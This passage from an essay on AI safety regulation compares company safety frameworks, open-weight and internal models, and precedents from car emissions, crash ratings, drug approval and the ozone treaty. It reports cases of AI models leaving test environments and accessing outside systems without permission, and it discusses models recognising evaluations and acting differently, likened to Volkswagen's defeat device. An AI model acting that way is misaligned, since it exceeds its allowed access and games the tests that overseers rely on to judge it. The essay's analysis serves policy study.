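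Anthropic's requirements for itself also depend on its rivals. If it has built such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining the general approach to *Time*. He said one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

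This clause means the alignment subsidy could have a further benefit. If a mandatory bar put Anthropic well ahead of its rivals, the company's policy would commit it to use some of that lead for safety. A developer with a large lead does the same in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to requiring a pass because it commits the company to hold back risky High-level models, but OpenAI judges its own models. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. In May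 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also defines levels of dangerous capability that trigger a review of the safeguards. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

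| Rule | What it requires | Stricter for more capable systems? | Can it relax if rivals are careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A procedure, with power to restrict sales | Yes, above a computing threshold | No |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and following one's own framework | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides |
| White House accord | A voluntary procedure | No set levels | No stated allowance |
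| Anthropic's policy | Some fixed protections, otherwise procedure and disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | A pass, in the company's own judgement | Yes | Yes, under conditions |
| Google's framework | A safety review by the company | Yes | Yes, as of February 2025 |

The clauses about rivals reverse the intended effect of a safety bar. In the worked example, B's neglect of safety would allow A to spend less on it, so the least careful company would influence everyone's standard. SB 53 does not solve this, because a company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in its published framework is still following that framework.

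Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and then revised it four times by July. Some changes were minor, and one gave the trust its power to request outside reviews. Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It explained that rushing would make the tests worse, which is plausible, but a company could not extend a legal deadline on its own.

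### Developers in other countries

A bar in one country affects a foreign developer only if the developer wants to sell there. A large market therefore has much more influence than a small one. Suppose B can apply its safeguards only to European customers. In the original example, A would then lead by 10 in Europe, but B would still lead by 20 elsewhere. If B leaves Europe instead, A gains all of B's customers there, while B keeps its full capability everywhere else and avoids the cost of complying.

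In the longer run, B can stay ahead despite losing Europe if developers earn most of the money for their next systems in markets without a bar. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to prevent a race to the bottom.

"Safety" can also mean different things in different countries. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before companies offer certain services to the public, but the rules mostly concern prohibited content. A developer might be very good at passing such an assessment without being any better at preventing its model from deceiving people or helping with weapons.

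In one story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of short fictional warnings, the United States almost completely bans advanced AI. Researchers move to countries such as India and Australia, and within a few years the same dangerous systems exist where people care less about safety. The story concerns a ban, so it is weaker evidence against a bar that good developers can meet. A company that can comply by using 1% more computing has less reason to leave a country than one that would have to close. The collection also presents its stories as exaggerated illustrations, not forecasts.

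### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run, study and adapt it on their own computers, but they can also train it to ignore its safeguards. After release, the developer can't watch for misuse or take the model back if a problem appears, and filters on the developer's servers don't apply to copies running elsewhere.

A fair test of such a model would therefore have to include attempts to remove its safeguards, which makes the bar much harder to meet. If A and B have equally well-behaved models but B publishes its weights, B could fail the test while A passes. That difference reflects a real danger for risks such as biological weapons, but it may not for other risks. Open release also has safety benefits, since it lets outside researchers examine a model more thoroughly.

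Another story in the same collection describes a law that forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence. Every useful open model disappears, and customers have to buy from a few large companies, whose profits double. The law in the story defines a large model by the computing used to train it. A bar based on capability and danger would leave harmless open models alone, but the most capable open models might still be unable to pass.

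Enforcement is also harder, because a regulator can't prevent people from downloading a dangerous model that a developer abroad has published. The regulator can still impose a bar on companies that build products with the model, which amounts to a floor on D alone. If G gives the model away and earns nothing from D's sales, it has no reason to reduce its safety work in response, so the backfiring effect disappears. But D then has to do all the safety work itself, and the rule doesn't stop a criminal who uses the model privately.

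In the United States, a law could require approval before a company publishes a model's weights. Mark and Scher think the weights probably don't count as protected speech, though the algorithms probably do. The courts have not settled the question.

### Systems that companies use internally

A test before release does not cover systems that developers never release, even though these systems can cause harm. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

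Internal use can also weaken the alignment subsidy. Suppose B's system fails the test and B needs six months to fix it. A gains customers during those months, but B can use the unsafe system to write code and run experiments for its next model. If the system is much better at AI research than A's, B may gain more than it loses from the delay. Similarly, Anthropic's pause in November, as Eadicicco described it, applied to the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause does not by itself prevent a company from using them internally.

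The most important case may be a system that automates AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold for this met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. By then, a company with such a system might gain more by keeping it for its own use than by selling access.

Some rules cover part of this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state. The White House accord calls for monitoring during training as well as deployment. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any used for large-scale research without human supervision. But Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model meets this description,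 so it may already be using the model when outsiders learn of the danger. The EU's AI Act, however, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

A regulator could close more of the gap by applying the bar earlier. Mark and Scher analyse a form of approval regulation that could cover training as well as release, and compare it to the way US regulators follow a new drug through several stages before it reaches patients. A developer would then need permission to train a system above a certain size, and perhaps again before giving its own staff wide access. The model wouldn't exist yet at the first check, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the results of its earlier models.

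## What happened when other industries had to pass safety tests

No country yet requires advanced AI systems to pass the kind of safety test that the alignment-subsidy argument describes, so nobody can check the argument's predictions against AI developers' market shares. Companies in other industries have faced safety tests for decades. The most useful cases are limits on car exhaust, car crash-test ratings, new drug approvals and the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

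### Car exhaust: Honda and Volkswagen

A US law of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. According to Honda's *Introducing the CVCC*, the world's carmakers said such limits would be almost impossible to meet. Honda, then a leading motorcycle maker with a small car business, had set up an air pollution research group in 1965.

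Most of the industry expected to need catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine. Honda changed the engine itself. Abernathy and Ronan (1980), in *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine*, explain that each cylinder had a small extra chamber containing a mixture rich in fuel. This lit easily and then ignited a much leaner mixture in the main chamber, which burned slowly and at a lower peak temperature. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested prototypes in 1972, with these results in grams per mile:

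| Pollutant | Average ordinary engine | Honda's engine | Limit for 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unburned fuel | 3.9 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 21.0 | 1.96 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.2 | 0.81 | 3.1 |

Time's *Autos* reported that this was the first engine to pass all the 1975 criteria, and that Honda, unlike most other carmakers, dropped its request for a one-year delay.

Honda also expected to comply more cheaply than its rivals. One estimate put the extra price of a car with the new engine at about $170, compared with about $350 for the devices an ordinary engine would need. The $180 difference was nearly 7% of the 1975 price of a Honda Civic ($2,729). These were forecasts, but they are the closest thing in this case to a measure of the subsidy.

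Honda's US sales rose from 41,719 cars in 1974 to 102,389 in 1975, when it introduced the engine there, and to 223,633 in 1977. But petrol had become much more expensive after the 1973 oil crisis, and the Civic with the new engine had the best official mileage and the lowest price of any car in the United States. Other small imported cars sold well without Honda's engine. Datsun's sales rose by 39% in 1975 and Subaru's by 81%, although Volkswagen's fell by 20%. Honda's sales grew faster than any of theirs, but it also increased its number of US dealers by more than a third.

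Even Honda's own sales are hard to interpret. Abernathy and Ronan list about half of the 1975 cars as the "Civic 1200", separately from the models named after the new engine, and do not make clear which engine it had. If the engine was conventional, the models named after the new engine account for about 52,000 of the 61,000 extra cars, though some of their buyers would otherwise have bought an ordinary Civic.

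*The 1975 Honda Civic CVCC Was a Spark*, from the enthusiast magazine Petrolicious, argues that meeting the emissions limits would not by itself have attracted American buyers, since every other carmaker was complying too. Japanese Nostalgic Car's *50 Year Club* points to the car's mileage and to its lack of a catalytic converter, which leaded petrol damages, so drivers could fill up anywhere. The same engine was both clean and economical, so sales figures can't fully separate the two effects. The law probably mattered most by giving Honda a reason to build the engine, and fuel prices then drove much of the demand.

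The law also became weaker before it could give Honda its full advantage. In 1973 the EPA gave carmakers an extra year and set looser interim limits, and Congress later postponed the full limits again. These delays gave Honda's rivals more time to meet limits that Honda had already met. Some of the American carmakers' objections also turned out to be wrong. Ford's engineers had doubted that Honda's design would work in large American engines, but Honda fitted it to a Chevrolet Impala, which then met the original 1975 limits and used slightly less fuel.

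Rivals could also license the technology. Ford reportedly paid $3 million and agreed to pay royalties, and Toyota, Chrysler and Isuzu also signed agreements. Licensing gave Honda another way to earn money from the technology, but it also made it easier for rivals to catch up.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests without staying clean on the road. In September 2015, the EPA announced that software in the cars detected when they were being tested from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The cars turned on their full pollution controls during the test, but in ordinary driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers from West Virginia University helped uncover the fraud by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on roads.

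Volkswagen had sold these cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, so it benefited from false passes for about six years. The fines, repairs and compensation eventually cost it far more than it could have saved, but carmakers that had complied did not get back the sales they had lost.

### Crash tests and the side that testers measured

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by insurers, crash-tests cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A car can go on sale with a poor rating, so the ratings give safer carmakers an advantage only if customers prefer better-rated cars.

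In 2012 IIHS introduced a demanding test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Most models did badly at first, but two-thirds of 2017 models earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Carmakers had strengthened the compartment around the occupants, and many had lengthened the side airbags.

Carmakers that did well early seem to have gained sales. The *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* compared sales in the week before the first results with sales in the week after. Dealers who gave figures sold 41% more of the Volvo S60, which had done well, and 18% more Volvos overall. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* reports that sales of the Subaru Forester rose 14% while sales of the Jeep Patriot fell 2%. This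 is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because one week is short and the dealers who answered may not have been typical. By 2017 a good rating no longer set a car apart from most of its competitors.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, use a better method to separate the award's effect from the car's quality. IIHS changes the requirements for its "Top Safety Pick" award most years, so two cars with identical test results can receive different awards in different years. If the award affects sales, the car with the award should sell better even though it did no better in the tests.

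It is harder to establish whether good ratings save lives. IIHS researchers later calculated that drivers of cars rated good in the 2012 test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. They adjusted for the car's type and weight and for driver characteristics such as age. But *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) warns that careful drivers may choose cars with better ratings, which would make those cars look safer than they are. The cars probably did become somewhat safer, though, because manufacturers physically changed them.

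The format of the ratings matters too. In a four-level system, a carmaker gains nothing by making a car slightly safer than the top level requires. Liu and colleagues simulated buyers seeing a precise score instead, and estimated that deaths would fall by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States, because people would choose different cars. Carmakers might respond by investing less in safety, but the researchers thought only a large reduction would cancel the benefit. This supports publishing AI developers' scores as well as whether they passed.

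Carmakers did not always protect the passenger as well as the driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) repeated the driver-side crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating again. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver side.

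The protection for drivers was real, so this was not cheating like Volkswagen's. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But an outside inspection would have missed some of the difference. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides under its bumper cover but performed much worse on the passenger's side.

IIHS repeated an older, less demanding test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs and found little difference between the sides. It explained that many carmakers also sell in countries where the driver sits on the right and testers crash that side of the car. No other organisation gave carmakers a similar reason to protect the passenger's side in the 2012 test. IIHS therefore added a passenger-side test. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that from the 2018 model year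 a car needed at least an acceptable result in that test to win the highest award.

Crash ratings also leave out some of the harm to other people. A heavier car protects its own occupants better but endangers those in the other vehicle. Duong and Scott cite earlier estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. Frontal ratings are designed to leave out the effect of weight, since the test simulates a collision between cars of equal weight. Duong and Scott calculate that if the ratings included the protection weight provides, buyers would choose heavier cars and cause up to $215 million of immediate harm to others. An AI safety rating could fail in the same way if it mainly rewarded protection for the customer.

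### Drug approval and the cost of a strict test

Drug regulation is closer to a mandatory safety test. US drugmakers already had to show that a new drug was safe when a 1962 law also required them to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it worked.

Fewer new drugs appeared afterward. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank generally critical of regulation, the average fell from 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. By 1976, according to the same article, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

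Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared the money that the law stopped patients from wasting on ineffective new drugs with the benefits they lost because effective ones never arrived. Peltzman found that the losses were much larger, with a net effect like a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, reports that Peltzman found the law had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that were ineffective. If so, the test kept out good and bad drugs in about equal proportion and gave the makers of better drugs no advantage.

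That conclusion depends on what would have happened without the law. New drugs might have become rarer anyway, for example because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Drugmakers had also just seen the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused thousands of birth defects, and might have become more cautious without being forced to. In 1975 the same journal published a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins disputing Peltzman's analysis.

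The law's record also suggests that the test could separate effective drugs from ineffective ones. The FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors and patients had been buying many of these for years, so the market had evidently not removed them on its own.

*Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for both health and the wider economy. This supports Peltzman's point that delay can be very harmful, but the evidence comes from an emergency in which a few months mattered more than usual.

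The law seems to have helped large companies. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* concludes that regulation was a major cause of the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and that large multinational companies came to produce a larger share of the industry's innovation. A small company with one promising drug may be unable to pay for the trials, and fixed testing costs could similarly shut out a small AI developer with a safe system.

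### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed most regulation for the next decade, but came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

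The United States had already acted alone in 1978, when it banned most CFC spray cans and European governments did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. When DuPont later supported limits, it wanted them to be international and wanted assurance that European producers would not gain from them.

DuPont also had a commercial reason to change its position. CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s. These would cost customers five to ten times as much, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained available. Making them also required advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would limit the number of competitors. A treaty could therefore give DuPont a more profitable business. Glas, in *Du Pont's position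 on CFCs*, gives the company's own explanation that its position followed the best available science. Both explanations may be partly right, since the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer in 1985 had made strict regulation much more likely.

The substitutes were not ready for sale when DuPont changed its position. Smith (1998) notes that the company had stopped spending on them in the early 1980s, and that its research budget for them rose to normal levels only in 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required them to halve CFC production. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives. Governments had acted before a solution was finished, relying on evidence that one was feasible.

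The Montreal Protocol halted 99% of global production of the chemicals it covers, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Its effect on competition is less clear. Maxwell and Briscoe count the large chemical companies as joint winners and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. But DuPont gained less than it had hoped. The US Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water or avoid cleaning them, and smaller companies such as Petroferm entered the market with new solvents, as The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes.

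DuPont had made more ozone-depleting CFCs than any other company and had fought the rules against them for years, so it was not the safer company in any ordinary sense. It gained from the rules because it could make the replacement. A safety requirement favors the companies that can most easily meet it, regardless of how responsibly they behaved before.

Some of the substitutes protected the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. According to C2ES (2015), a US climate policy organisation, governments discussing how to replace them worried that a few companies might hold the patents on the new substitutes and limit others' access. A company that owns the only good way to comply with a mandatory standard may gain more from it than its safety work deserves.

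### When such tests work, and how AI differs

Tests improved safety most clearly when they measured something definite. An inspector can weigh a car's pollution, measure how far a barrier enters the cabin or identify a banned chemical. Even these tests covered only part of what mattered, as the unprotected passengers and the new greenhouse gases show. AI safety has many more parts, and its tests share no standard unit like grams per mile, so two tests can give conflicting results for the same model, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

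Having a workable substitute also made a large difference. Carmakers could meet exhaust limits with converters or Honda's engine, and a few millimetres of extra metal helped in some crash tests. Chemical companies knew roughly which compounds to develop. A drugmaker whose drug doesn't work has no such substitute, which helps explain why a stricter test could mean fewer drugs. AI developers have cheap remedies for some problems and none for others. Required tests for problems with cheap remedies could work like the exhaust limits, while tests for unsolved problems could work more like drug approval, with long delays that favour companies able to afford them.

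The safer company gains most when it has a substitute and its rivals don't, but that advantage tends to be temporary. Most carmakers caught up on the 2012 crash test within about five years, and Honda sold its solution to competitors. AI methods can spread faster because a developer can copy a published training technique without rebuilding a factory.

Enforcement at the border also mattered. The United States applied its exhaust limits to both imported and domestic cars, which allowed a Japanese company to benefit from an American law. The 1978 ban on CFC spray cans didn't stop European producers from selling theirs elsewhere, whereas the Montreal Protocol covered most producers and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments can stop a shipment of cars or chemicals much more easily than they can stop people from downloading a model. A regulator must also be willing to enforce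 a deadline that most of the industry says it can't meet, and the EPA was unwilling to do so in 1973.

The largest difference is that an AI model may recognize a test and change its behavior in response. A car can't move steel to the side about to be hit in a crash test, and a drug can't work only during a trial. Volkswagen's cars did behave differently during emissions tests, but investigators could find the software that caused this and hold people responsible for it. If an AI model develops evaluation awareness during training, there may be no such software to find and nobody who intended the result.

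Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, where the excess pollution appeared on every trip. The same method would be much less likely to catch an AI system that rarely misbehaves. An AI system can also change after it passes a test. A carmaker sells the design it tested, but an AI developer may update its model within weeks, and customers may connect it to tools the testers never tried.
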